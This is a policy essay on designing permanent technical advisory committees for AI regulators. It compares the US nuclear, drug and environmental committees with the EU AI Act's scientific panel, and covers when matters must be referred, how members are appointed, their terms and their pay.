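# Designing permanent technical advisory committees for AI regulators

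## What a technical advisory committee does for a regulator

A technical advisory committee is a standing group of outside experts who advise a regulator. The regulator is sometimes required to consult the committee, but it makes the final decision and need not follow the advice. Members usually keep their jobs in universities, hospitals or laboratories, and meet several times a year to examine the regulator's hardest scientific questions, such as whether a reactor design is safe or whether a clinical trial shows that a drug works. Such committees have advised US nuclear, drug and environmental agencies for decades. The European Union appointed one for artificial intelligence in June 2026.

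### Why a regulator with its own staff asks outsiders

The most obvious use of a technical advisory committee is to supply expertise when a regulator cannot employ enough specialists. In 1962 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to establish that new drugs work, whereas earlier law had covered only their safety. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reports that the agency lacked the specialists for this and turned to outsiders. Between 1966 and 1970, expert panels under contract reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations for the FDA.

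The FDA kept its advisory committees even after it hired the expertise it had lacked, so a lack of in-house expertise cannot be the whole reason for having them. Committees also check staff judgement. Staff who have worked on an application for years can stop seeing its weak points, and agency heads have few ways to tell when this has happened. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. The commissioners therefore get a second assessment of the design the staff reviewed.

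Committees can also affect how credible a decision is. In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against COVID-19 without convening a committee and without reliable evidence that the drug reduced deaths. Many people thought the decision was political, and the agency soon revoked the authorisation. That December, its advisers discussed the data on the first two COVID-19 vaccines in public meetings. Daval and Kesselheim credit those meetings with helping the vaccines gain wider acceptance. That is plausible, but the vaccines, unlike hydroxychloroquine, were also backed by large trials, so it is hard to say how much the meetings helped.

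The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a clearer case because the FDA did ask its advisory committee. No member voted for approval, but the agency approved the drug in 2021. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the outcry among medical, legal and public health experts was unprecedented in the agency's history. A regulator that asks for advice in public exposes itself to criticism if it ignores the answer, which gives non-binding advice much of its force.

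A committee can also give early warning of danger. Two committee meetings on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to the first reports in the popular press that it might harm the heart, before it left the market in 2004. The warning was not enough, however, and Daval and Kesselheim cite an estimate of 38,000 deaths. An open meeting can make a danger public, but someone with authority still has to act. The EU has made warning a formal task of its AI experts, who can send the regulator a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose AI model may pose a risk at Union level.

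The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* also lists less high-minded motives for creating a committee, such as moving a controversial choice out of a charged political arena or reducing workload. A designer should know which purpose matters most, because different purposes call for different designs. A regulator that only needs information may be able to get it by phoning the right specialist privately. A committee meant to check the staff's work needs distance from the staff, and one meant to add credibility needs proceedings that outsiders can watch.

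### Bodies that look similar

Several other bodies give regulators technical help, and their rules do not transfer well to an advisory committee.

Ad hoc inquiries, such as the drug panels of 1966 to 1970, take up one question and disband. They can study it in depth, but whoever appoints the members already knows what the dispute is and can choose them accordingly. The next dispute also starts with new people. A permanent committee has its members in place before a case arrives, and some of them will remember what they advised last time.

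A technical advisory committee mostly questions measurements that other people have made, whereas an in-house testing institute employs government staff to run experiments on models. US law bases this distinction on employment, so a group composed wholly of federal employees does not count as an advisory committee. The distinction is less clear in the EU, where the European Commission may also appoint its outside AI experts to evaluate models on its behalf. When it does, it must consider whether that work would compromise their impartiality in any task they already have.

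An auditor works under contract, often for the company being inspected, and checks whether that company meets a given standard. Committee members may also be paid (ACRS members receive a daily fee), but their pay comes from the government, and they often consider what the standard should be.

Unlike a body that makes decisions, such as a licensing commission, an advisory committee has no legal responsibility for the result. Chester's *Advisory Committees*, an FDA account of its own panels, states that they "have no authority to make decisions on behalf of the agency".

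The stakeholder forum is the easiest to mistake for an expert committee, because experts sit on both. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, provides for one of each. Its expert committee is the scientific panel of independent experts (the EU scientific panel), and its stakeholder forum is the Advisory Forum. The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of both on 1 June 2026. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The FRA (2026), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, counts itself and four other permanent members in addition to the 174.

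*Article 67*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, sets the rules for the forum. Article 68 and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set the rules for the panel. The two sets of rules differ on nearly every point that matters to someone designing a committee.

| | EU scientific panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 individuals, the legal maximum | 174 appointed members and five permanent bodies |
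| Basis of selection | Up-to-date expertise and independence, with limits by nationality | Balance among industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Industry holds some of the seats by design |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models and their risks | The whole AI Act, including technical standards |
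| Who can start work | The AI Office, national authorities or the members themselves | The European Commission or the AI Board (the member states' representatives), by request |
| Leadership | A chair and a vice-chair, on the members' recommendation | Two elected co-chairs |

The forum's leadership is also balanced between commercial and non-commercial members. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, members elected one co-chair from a Portuguese data analytics company and one from a digital rights organisation, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Members then discussed AI companions and AI agents in small groups. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, wanted advice on both topics.

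The forum is no less important than the expert panel, because companies know what a rule will cost to apply and civil society groups often hear of harms first. Before the appointments, civil society groups objected in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that important decisions were already under way while the Act's only formal channel for such input did not yet exist. But a regulator has to know whether the agreement it receives is a settlement among interests, reached in a forum, or an expert panel's judgement about evidence.

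US law makes the same distinction for each committee member. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that an expert normally joins as a "special government employee", who owes the government their own best judgement and must file a financial disclosure. A "representative" speaks for an outside group such as an industry or a union. Agencies expect representatives to be partial and do not review them for conflicts of interest, so an agency that labels an industry scientist a representative is also choosing not to examine that scientist's finances. Both kinds of member can sit on one committee, but on FDA committees, consumer and patient representatives may vote only if they have the scientific expertise and no conflict of interest bars them.

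### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Nearly everything known about US advisory committees comes from those governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. Committees had multiplied after the Second World War, and Congress suspected that many were wasteful and that some let private interests quietly influence policy. Stuessy and Marchsteiner count 1,021 committees under the Act in the 2023 fiscal year, 58 per cent of them required by statute.

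The current text, U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), confines committees to advice unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. Its main requirements are these:

- **A charter.** Before it may meet, a committee needs a charter on file that states its objectives, its duties, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. Most committees lapse after two years unless someone renews them. Congress can give a committee a longer life by statute, though the charter still needs refiling every two years.
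- **Balanced membership.** Members must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and of the committee's functions. The law also calls for provisions to keep the appointing authority, and any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice.
- **Open meetings.** The public may attend, and may speak or file statements subject to reasonable rules. Federal regulations normally require 15 days' notice. An agency head can close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, but has to give the reasons in writing.
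- **Published records.** Minutes, transcripts, drafts and working papers are open to inspection, apart from material exempt under freedom-of-information law. The chair certifies that the minutes are accurate.
- **A government officer.** A designated federal employee calls each meeting or approves it in advance, approves the agenda, attends, and may adjourn the meeting in the public interest.

A committee can be wholly independent in its opinions and still be unable to meet unless the agency's officer agrees. The Act does not fix how an agency picks members, and the regulations exempt subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, so much of the drafting can happen out of public view. When a committee that advises the President issues a public report, the President must, within a year, send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. The Act places no such duty on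 an agency that receives advice from its own committee.

### The committees with a record

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the hazards of proposed and existing reactors and on the adequacy of proposed safety standards. It has had its present name since 1953 and has been a statutory committee since 1957, according to the NRC's *ACRS History*. It has at most 15 members. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum the statute allows.

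The FDA's advisory committees advise it on drugs, vaccines and other biological products, medical devices and a few other subjects such as tobacco. The agency began consulting outsiders in the 1960s and formalized the practice through standing committees in the 1970s. Daval and Kesselheim counted 34 committees in 2023, including one for devices that has 18 panels. For most products, the FDA chooses whether to convene a committee.

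Two committees advise the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the EPA (2021), the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), established in 1977, advises on the technical basis of national air-quality standards, while the Science Advisory Board (SAB), established in 1978, advises on the science behind the agency's major actions generally. The SAB's charter provides for about 45 members. The EPA dismissed the whole board in 2021 and again in March 2025, and had not replaced it by July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* (2025).

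The EU scientific panel advises the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. It advises on the risks of general-purpose AI models, how to evaluate them, and which ones the law should class as posing systemic risk. Members serve renewable 24-month terms. The European Commission lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models and technical developments in model monitoring and self-improving AI.

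### What a designer has to choose

The choices come in a rough order, since each limits the next. The designer first decides which matters the regulator must refer to the committee and which it may handle alone. The designer then decides who appoints the members, how long they serve, and who can remove them. Rules on conflicts of interest follow, and these are awkward in AI because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. After that, the designer decides who sets the agenda and words the questions, how members discuss, vote and record disagreement, and how the regulator must respond to the committee's advice.

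The older committees are the best available evidence on all of these points. Their agencies, like an AI regulator, make technical decisions with little time, incomplete data and pressure from industry. The committees have also lasted long enough for their weaknesses to show.

The evidence has limits, though. Nobody assigned cases to committees at random. The FDA picks most of the cases its advisers see and does not routinely explain its choices, so comparing decisions made with and without a committee partly measures which cases the agency found difficult. Drugs and reactors also differ from AI models. A drug committee typically examines a finished product, with trial data, before it goes on sale, and a reactor application can take years. The AI Act has no such licensing step for general-purpose models, and a company may replace a model within months. Fifteen days' notice of a meeting causes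 little delay in a reactor review, but it could take up most of the time available when a model already in use starts causing problems. The only committee here that was built for AI has existed for six months, which is long enough to study its rules but not to judge its results.

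## Deciding which matters must go to the committee

Under discretionary referral, the regulator alone chooses which cases the committee sees, so it can keep its weakest work away from the committee. Legislators can prevent this with compulsory referral, a legal duty to send a whole class of cases to the committee before the regulator decides them. However, members then spend time on cases where they have nothing useful to add.

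Since 1957, US law has required the ACRS to review every application for a new power reactor. The government is now cutting back the committee's other work, and Congress is considering whether to loosen that requirement, so both sides of the debate have recently had to set out their reasons and figures in writing.

### How reactor review became compulsory

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme and later also regulated private reactors, set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop", as quoted in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026), a Columbia University study of the committee's history and costs. In 1950 the AEC added a second committee to advise on where to put reactors. The two committees'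 work overlapped, and in July 1953 the AEC merged them into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). No law required the AEC to publish what the committee wrote.

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi-1 reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium, and according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023) it was far more complex than the water-cooled designs in earlier applications. The ACRS told the AEC in an internal report that it had too little information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It doubted the company could settle the open questions on schedule, and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors.

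The AEC was more optimistic and did not tell Congress about the report, but one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, did. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, demanded a copy. The AEC offered one on condition that the legislators keep it confidential, but they refused. It did not give Michigan's governor a copy either. On 2 August 1956 the AEC voted three to one for a construction permit, with Murray against. It labelled the permit "conditional", meaning the company had to resolve the safety questions before it could get an operating licence.

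The AEC had consulted its experts, so the Fermi dispute was mainly about secrecy. Congress could have ordered the AEC only to publish the committee's reports, but without a duty to consult, an agency that has to publish advice can avoid embarrassment by not asking for any.

Staff of the Joint Committee argued in 1957 that the law should define when the ACRS must review an application and issue a public report. The AEC objected that publicity would make the committee less candid, but the staff thought it unreasonable to suppose that experts would change their findings because the public might read them. A vice-president of the insurer Liberty Mutual supported the bill's aims but worried that people might refuse to serve if their reports could become a matter of public controversy. The head of General Electric's atomic products division also supported the bill's aims, and he favoured publication.

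Congress passed the law later that year, as part of the Price-Anderson Act on liability for nuclear accidents. Under section 182b of the amended Atomic Energy Act, the committee "shall review each application" for a power reactor or a testing facility, and its report goes into the public record unless security classification prevents it. Section 29 gives the committee a wider duty to advise on reactor hazards and safety standards.

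The AEC read the new law as covering amendments to permits and licences too, so even minor technical changes could go through full review. In 1961 AEC staff and Joint Committee staff each recommended reserving the committee for significant or novel problems. Frank Gifford, who then chaired the ACRS, told Congress that the committee did not want to consider changes "down to the thread of every nut and bolt". He still wanted it to see every substantial change, because he did not think anyone could yet judge the effects of even fairly small ones. Congress compromised in 1962 by having the committee keep reviewing every application for a new plant, but review an amendment only if the AEC thought it advisable. That is still the law, though regulations later added other compulsory reviews, including one for every renewal of a reactor's licence.

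### From application to letter

The review of Hermes, a test reactor proposed by Kairos Power, followed the usual sequence. After the NRC accepted the application for a construction permit, its staff spent about 14 months reviewing it and writing a draft safety evaluation. ACRS subcommittees can start their own review before the staff finish the draft. They held five meetings on Hermes, totaling about 53 hours.

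The full committee, which meets about ten times a year, then considered the draft. Its members look at the plant as a whole and concentrate on its main safety issues, rather than repeating the staff's check of the design against each regulation. Usually at least part of the meeting is open to the public.

The committee sent its letter on Hermes 3.1 months after the draft evaluation. It recommended that the NRC grant the permit and described novel features of the design that Kairos would have to address when it applied for an operating licence. The staff issued their final evaluation about a month later. When a letter recommends changes, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any dispute. An environmental review and a hearing stage must also finish before the commissioners can grant a permit. They granted the Hermes permit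 in 2023.

Kairos also applied to build Hermes 2, which uses the same type of reactor. This time three subcommittee meetings took about 19 hours, the letter came 1.4 months after the draft, and the staff completed their evaluation two days later. A committee that must review every case can therefore still spend much less time on one similar to a case it has already reviewed.

### What the committee changed

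Several of the committee's best-known contributions to reactor safety began with a question about one plant. In 1964, while reviewing the Connecticut Yankee plant, it called for a study of what would happen if a control rod shot out of the reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so suddenly losing one can make the power surge. According to Nuclear News, no earlier licensing report had contained such a request. Designers of large reactors then either limited how much any one rod could affect the power or added a restraint to hold the rods in.

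By the mid-1960s companies were proposing much more powerful reactors, and the committee worried that if the emergency cooling failed, the fuel might melt and breach the containment, the structure meant to keep radioactive material in. In 1966 General Electric responded by adding two systems to its plans for the Dresden-3 plant, a backup for flooding the core and another that lowered the pressure so that cooling water could get in. Westinghouse changed its own designs later that year. The committee also prodded the AEC into setting up a task force on meltdowns. The task force's report and the committee's recommendations helped lead the AEC to commission the Reactor Safety Study, from which today's methods for estimating the probability of severe reactor accidents developed.

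The committee also pressed the AEC in 1966 to study emergency planning. That work eventually led to federal regulations setting minimum requirements for emergency plans at nuclear plants.

By contrast, the committee's work on the first numerical safety goals did not depend on an application. In May 1979, seven weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, it wrote that such goals could serve as yardsticks for engineers. It accepted that estimates of risk were uncertain and that many decisions would still rest mainly on judgement. In 1980 it developed a trial set of goals, which the NRC later used as the basis for its Safety Goal Policy. Compulsory review of applications would not have produced this work, which needed a committee with the time and freedom to take up general questions.

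All these examples come from accounts sympathetic to the committee, and nobody knows how many of the changes the staff or the companies would have made anyway. Most of the examples also date from a time when regulators had few settled rules to check a design against.

More recent reviews have often changed little. An early site permit approves a location for a reactor, and Bowen and colleagues examined the six that the NRC has issued since 2000. The committee recommended an action for only one, the permit for the Grand Gulf site in Mississippi. The committee asked the staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions after transport accidents on the Mississippi River, and the staff asked the applicant for more analysis.

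The committee has found more to question in novel designs. In 2020 it concluded that NuScale's small reactor could operate without undue risk, but it named several possible safety problems it wanted to revisit. By the time NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version in 2022, the company had changed the design to address them.

### The argument for ending compulsory review

In 1974 the AEC asked Congress to let its commissioners decide which applications the committee should review. A year later the newly created NRC proposed giving that choice to the committee instead, but Congress adopted neither proposal.

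The idea came back after Three Mile Island, when the NRC's action plan called for strengthening the ACRS by seeking legislation to end its compulsory jurisdiction, according to the NRC's *Task V.C*. Removing the duty to consult a committee can strengthen it because members who no longer have to report on routine cases can spend more time on hard ones. The committee agreed in January 1980 that it should have a stronger role. Compulsory review survived, though, and the NRC closed the matter after changing its regulations in April 1981 so that the committee could take part in making safety rules.

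Today's reformers make a similar argument about members' time. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a briefing from the office of Rep. Harshbarger, who sponsored the current reform bill, points out that in 1957 nuclear power was largely untested and the regulator had little expertise of its own. The NRC has since acquired a great deal. The briefing argues that if the committee must review every application equally, familiar cases can delay the novel designs that most need its attention.

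Members' time is scarce. They work at most 130 days a year, and the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026) assigns them 14 reactor designs or projects. These include reactors cooled by molten salt, which raise different safety questions from the water-cooled plants the NRC knows best.

Licence renewals are the reformers' best example. By July 2025 the NRC had approved 89 of them, and the committee had reviewed every one. To work more efficiently, the committee itself recently dropped the subcommittee meeting for renewals and shortened the full committee's discussion, which cut the time applicants and NRC staff spent with it by two-thirds.

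### How much time and money the reviews take

Critics also blame the committee for slow licensing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, calls the committee's reviews "lengthy" and often redundant. Bowen and colleagues tested the complaint about length using NRC records since 2000. For each application, they measured the time from the staff's advanced draft of the safety evaluation to the committee's letter, then divided it by the time from the application's acceptance to its final approval.

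| Approval | Acceptance to approval | Draft evaluation to committee's letter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (average of six) | 45 months | 2.4 months | 5.3% |
| Combined construction and operating licences (average of eight) | 85 months | 2.5 months | 2.9% |
| Hermes construction permit | about 24 months | 3.1 months | 12.7% |
| Hermes 2 construction permit | about 14 months | 1.4 months | 9.8% |

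Their main estimate, that the reviews took about 3 to 11 per cent of licensing time, is based on this measure. It leaves out work done in response to the letter and subcommittee meetings held before the draft was ready. One combined licence, for South Texas, involved 22 subcommittee meetings. If the 3.7 months that followed the Grand Gulf letter are included, the committee's review took between 16 and 24 per cent of that permit's total time.

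The estimate could also be too high. Staff need some time to finish their evaluation whether or not the committee recommends anything, and if the environmental review finishes last, shortening the safety review by two months may not lead to an earlier permit. Even with a generous allowance for work the measure doesn't count, the committee does not seem to be the main reason that a combined licence took seven years.

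The cost figures are weaker because the ACRS does not publish the cost of individual reviews. Bowen and colleagues instead divided the committee's annual operating costs by the number of reports it issued. This gave averages of about $245,000 per report in the 2023 fiscal year ($5.4 million for 22 reports) and about $183,000 in 2020 ($5.5 million for 30 reports). These averages mix short reports on a single technical topic with design reviews that took dozens of meetings. They also exclude what applicants and NRC staff spend preparing for meetings and answering questions, which Bowen and colleagues think could equal or exceed the committee's own costs.

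Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman, co-wrote the study, which draws on interviews with current and former ACRS members. It is probably more favourable to the committee than an applicant paying for the reviews would be. Even so, the study accepts that repeat applications for an approved design may not need a review, and that routine renewals should not get one automatically.

### The executive order

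President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, requires a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules to speed up licensing. Section 4(b) cuts the functions of the NRC's reactor safeguards committee to the statutory minimum. According to the NRC's public notice *731st Special Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, it also requires the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel and noteworthy". The order does not explain how to identify such issues or who should do it.

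An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the committee must still review every application for a new plant, but since June 2025 it has concentrated on the unusual parts of each one. The NRC says all the committee's reviews now focus on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. Subcommittees meet only when they have a specific issue to review. The committee looks at an operating reactor only if the commissioners refer a matter to it. In January 2026 it had two such referrals, one on the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan and one on first-of-a-kind increases in reactors' power output.

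Only the NRC's own regulations required the committee to review licence renewals, so the agency could drop the requirement without Congress. It first exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, reasoning that following the executive order was in the public interest. Bowen and colleagues call this poor regulatory practice, although they agree that the NRC should reconsider the underlying rule.

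In November 2026 the NRC moved to change the rule itself. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, describes its main effects:

- The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85. The commissioners could still refer an unusual one.
- The committee would need the commissioners' approval to start general reviews of its own.
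- Its reviews would exclude several subjects, including physical security and emergency planning outside the plant's boundary.
- It would stop reviewing the NRC's whole safety research programme every three years.

The NRC estimates that dropping reviews of renewals would save 87.5 hours each, or about 7,400 hours for all 85. Dropping the research reviews, which did not hold up any particular licence, would save 73,100 hours, roughly ten times as much.

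The rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments force the NRC to withdraw it. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a reprint of the agency's announcement, the ACRS chairman, Greg Halnon, says that the rule reflects the committee's mission. His statement is some evidence in the rule's favor, although the commissioners who issued the rule also appoint the committee's members.

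A duty to consult a committee achieves little if the committee cannot see the documents. In a letter of September 2026 posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked the NRC what part the ACRS had played in 27 rulemakings under the order. Proposed safety standards are within the ACRS's statutory remit, but another executive order, from February 2025, subjects the NRC's draft rules to White House review and restricts what the agency can share publicly. Bowen and colleagues warn that these limits could keep draft rules from the ACRS, because it normally has to meet in public.

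### The reform bill and who gets to choose

The version of the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act described by the Office of Rep. Harshbarger would change the statute so that the committee reviewed an application only when the NRC decided that it should, though the committee could recommend other safety issues for review. Democrats warned in July 2026 that one of the nuclear bills before the House could sideline independent safety experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*).

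William Kennedy, counsel for General Electric's atomic products division, made the best argument against letting the regulator choose which matters go to the committee. He told Congress in 1962 that the committee should be free to skip applications, but that this discretion should "repose in the ACRS and not in the Commission". The committee existed to check the staff's reviews, and he doubted that it could do so effectively if the staff decided which applications it saw.

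Bowen and colleagues add that the commissioners lack the committee's breadth of technical knowledge. They would probably rely on advice from staff, some of whom might prefer that nobody examined their analysis. Bowen and colleagues also point to political pressure. The administration dismissed one commissioner without cause, and others have told Congress that they fear it could happen again. A commission under pressure to approve reactors quickly might refer fewer of them to the committee.

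The wording of the bill matters more because the executive order cuts the committee's work to the statutory minimum, which currently includes reviewing every new plant. If Congress removed that duty and let the NRC decide what to refer, the minimum could fall to almost nothing without any change to the order.

The House had passed a different version by 9 November 2026. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*, the ACRS itself could decline issues that do not merit its attention. This is close to Kennedy's suggestion, the NRC's 1975 proposal and the Columbia study's recommendation. The bill also directs the committee towards issues that concern reactor design, matter for safety, are noteworthy or novel, and have not already come before it.

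Supporters of reform can fairly reply that a committee that controls its own workload may keep reviewing cases out of habit. The ACRS voluntarily shortened its renewal reviews, but the regulations required it to keep holding them, so nobody knows whether it would have stopped if allowed.

### Three ways to write the referral rule

A rule that sends **every case** to the committee is the best protection against a problem that the staff have missed or would rather not discuss. Nobody has to recognise a case as difficult before the experts see it, and Connecticut Yankee shows that an important question can come up during an ordinary application. Members also see enough routine cases to notice when something is unusual. But the workload grows with the number of applications, whether or not they raise anything new. The rule can also miss dangers that appear between applications, such as ageing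 in a plant that already has its licence. It also needs a fixed point at which every case arises, such as a licence application, and general-purpose models have no such point under the EU's AI Act.

Leaving referral to **the regulator's choice** works well for problems that the regulator already knows about and wants help with. It is quick and can cover matters that no one foresaw when writing the law. The Palisades restart reached the ACRS this way. Members of the public raised concerns at a meeting in September 2025, and the committee found the restart plan sound but advised the staff on cracking in the steam generator tubes. This rule misses cases where the regulator is overconfident, in a hurry or under political pressure. The FDA, which did not have to consult its advisers, authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 without doing so. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons whenever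 it bypasses the committee would help, but only after the decision.

Under a **threshold**, the committee reviews only cases that meet a stated test, such as a new type of reactor or a large increase in power. This saves members' time for the designs that staff know least about. It is probably the best starting point for most regulators, though much depends on how the test is worded. A test based on novelty would cover a molten-salt reactor but could miss a familiar plant with an unfamiliar fault, which roughly describes Palisades. Listing excluded subjects is risky too. The NRC's new rule would exclude much of emergency planning, which was one of the committee's main contributions in the 1960s.

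The safest approach would make review compulsory above a set threshold and let the committee call in any case below it. To use that power, members need to know about the cases they are not reviewing. When Congress made review of licence amendments optional in 1962, AEC commissioner Loren Olson expected the agency to keep sending the committee all of them, so that members could decide which deserved a formal report. A regulator could do the same with a short notice of each case, setting out what is new, what the staff were unsure about and what evidence they relied on. Members would still miss any problem that the staff had overlooked and that the notice gave no sign of, so it would be worth having them read a few randomly chosen routine cases in full each year.

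## Appointing members and protecting them from removal

A duty to consult a committee does little good if its seats are empty or the regulator can replace any member whose advice it dislikes. For all four bodies in the table below, whoever receives the advice also appoints the advisers. This is practical because the regulator knows which skills it lacks and may not listen to advisers imposed by someone else. But it leaves the advisers dependent on the agency they are supposed to check, which makes the rules about seats, terms and dismissal important.

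| | ACRS | Typical FDA drug committee | SAB | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 15 (nine in April 2026) | Often about 11 voting members | About 45 under its charter | At most 60, all appointed in June 2026 |
| Who sits | Specialists in reactor safety | Voting experts, a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative | Scientists, engineers and economists from outside the EPA | Individual experts, with limits by nationality |
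| Term | Four years | Up to four years | Usually two or three years | Two years, renewable |
| Who appoints | The NRC's commissioners | The FDA | The EPA's administrator | The European Commission |
| Who picks the chair | The members | The FDA | The EPA's administrator | The European Commission, on the members' recommendation |

### Size and expertise

The right size depends on how the committee works. ACRS members consider a whole plant together and send one letter, which is practical with 15 people and would be very hard with 60. The EU scientific panel works more like a pool of specialists. For each task, the Commission consults the panel's chair and may then appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work and drafts the result. A large pool makes it easier to find someone who knows a narrow subject, but perhaps only three members will have studied any given question closely.

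The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) listed eight areas of expertise, including testing what models can do, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies' own systems, the measurement of computing power, and loss of control over models. Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in at least one area. The call reserved no seats for any area, so a panel of 60 well-qualified people could still lack expertise in one of them.

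Nationality rules narrow the choice further. Under the European Commission's regulation on the panel, each EU member state, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have between one and three members if it has qualified applicants. Citizens of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the 60 seats, which leaves at most 12 for citizens of other countries, such as American, British and Canadian researchers. The rules go by citizenship, not place of work, so a French researcher in California would count toward France's limit of three. The Commission can relax the country limits if they would leave an important field uncovered, but not the four-fifths rule.

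The quotas have some merit because the panel also helps national authorities, who may trust it more if it includes someone from their own country. A national regulator does not need to balance nationalities, so it could appoint the best people it can find, including foreigners.

A legislature can also write the mix of expertise into law. The Clean Air Act requires the seven members of CASAC, the EPA's clean-air committee, to include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone representing state air-pollution agencies. The statute that created the ACRS, *42 USC 2039*, lists no fields and leaves the choice of members to the commissioners, although Stein writes in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that it requires recognised experts in engineering, risk assessment, materials science and related disciplines.

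Written requirements give outsiders a standard for judging appointments, and the outcome of a recent case about US vaccine advisers depended partly on one. For AI, though, a detailed statutory list of fields of expertise would soon be out of date. A list written in 2018 would probably have left out AI agents. It makes more sense for the law to require relevant expertise in general terms, and for the regulator to publish a new list of fields, with a minimum number of seats for each, whenever it calls for applicants.

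### Terms, chairs, pay and staff

ACRS members serve staggered terms. The earthquake engineer Annie Kammerer, a new member, received a four-year term in January 2026, while three of her colleagues' terms end in mid-2027. Staggering ensures that some members always remember earlier cases. It also prevents any single set of commissioners from choosing the whole committee, unless they stay in office for years or dismiss members early.

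All 60 members of the EU panel serve the same two-year term, and a replacement serves only the remainder, so every seat comes up for appointment in 2028. The Commission can renew members and will probably renew many. But a member who wants another term has some reason not to annoy the Commission, and the first renewal decision is at most two years away.

Short terms suit a subject in which knowledge goes out of date quickly. The Commission could get much the same benefit by appointing members for four years and replacing half of them every two years. It could still bring in 30 new people at each round, and the other 30 would already know the work. Making the terms non-renewable would remove members' incentive to please the Commission, although the panel would lose some good members only because their terms had ended.

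The ACRS's members elect their own leaders, and chose the current chairman, Halnon, and two other officers for 2026 (NRC, 2026). The EU panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, but the Commission appoints them, and its regulation does not require it to accept the recommendation. The Commission's control over the appointment matters more than it would in a committee where everyone works on every case, because the Commission consults the chair about who should get each task.

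ACRS members receive a daily fee for all their committee work, whether in meetings or elsewhere. The Commission, by contrast, pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Panel members can also start work themselves, such as a qualified alert about a dangerous model, but the regulation covers only their travel and perhaps subsistence costs, not their time. The work most likely to be unwelcome to the AI Office is therefore unpaid. Paying members by the day, up to an annual limit, would treat requested work and work they start themselves equally.

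The regulator also supplies the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest and monitors whether the panel follows its rules of procedure. The panel can adopt those rules only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to the final version. Shared staff save money and already know where to find information. The ACRS has a separate office inside the NRC, with an executive director who writes directly to the commissioners. This seems the better model for a committee meant to check the regulator's own staff.

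### What empty seats do

In April 2026 that executive director, Marissa Bailey, asked the commissioners for permission to look for one new member. Her memo, *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* (Bailey, 2026), shows how thinly staffed the ACRS has become. It had nine members, and three of their terms would end in mid-2027. One of those three, who did not want another term, was the only member whose main expertise was in advanced reactor fuels, chemical engineering and the behaviour of materials at high temperatures.

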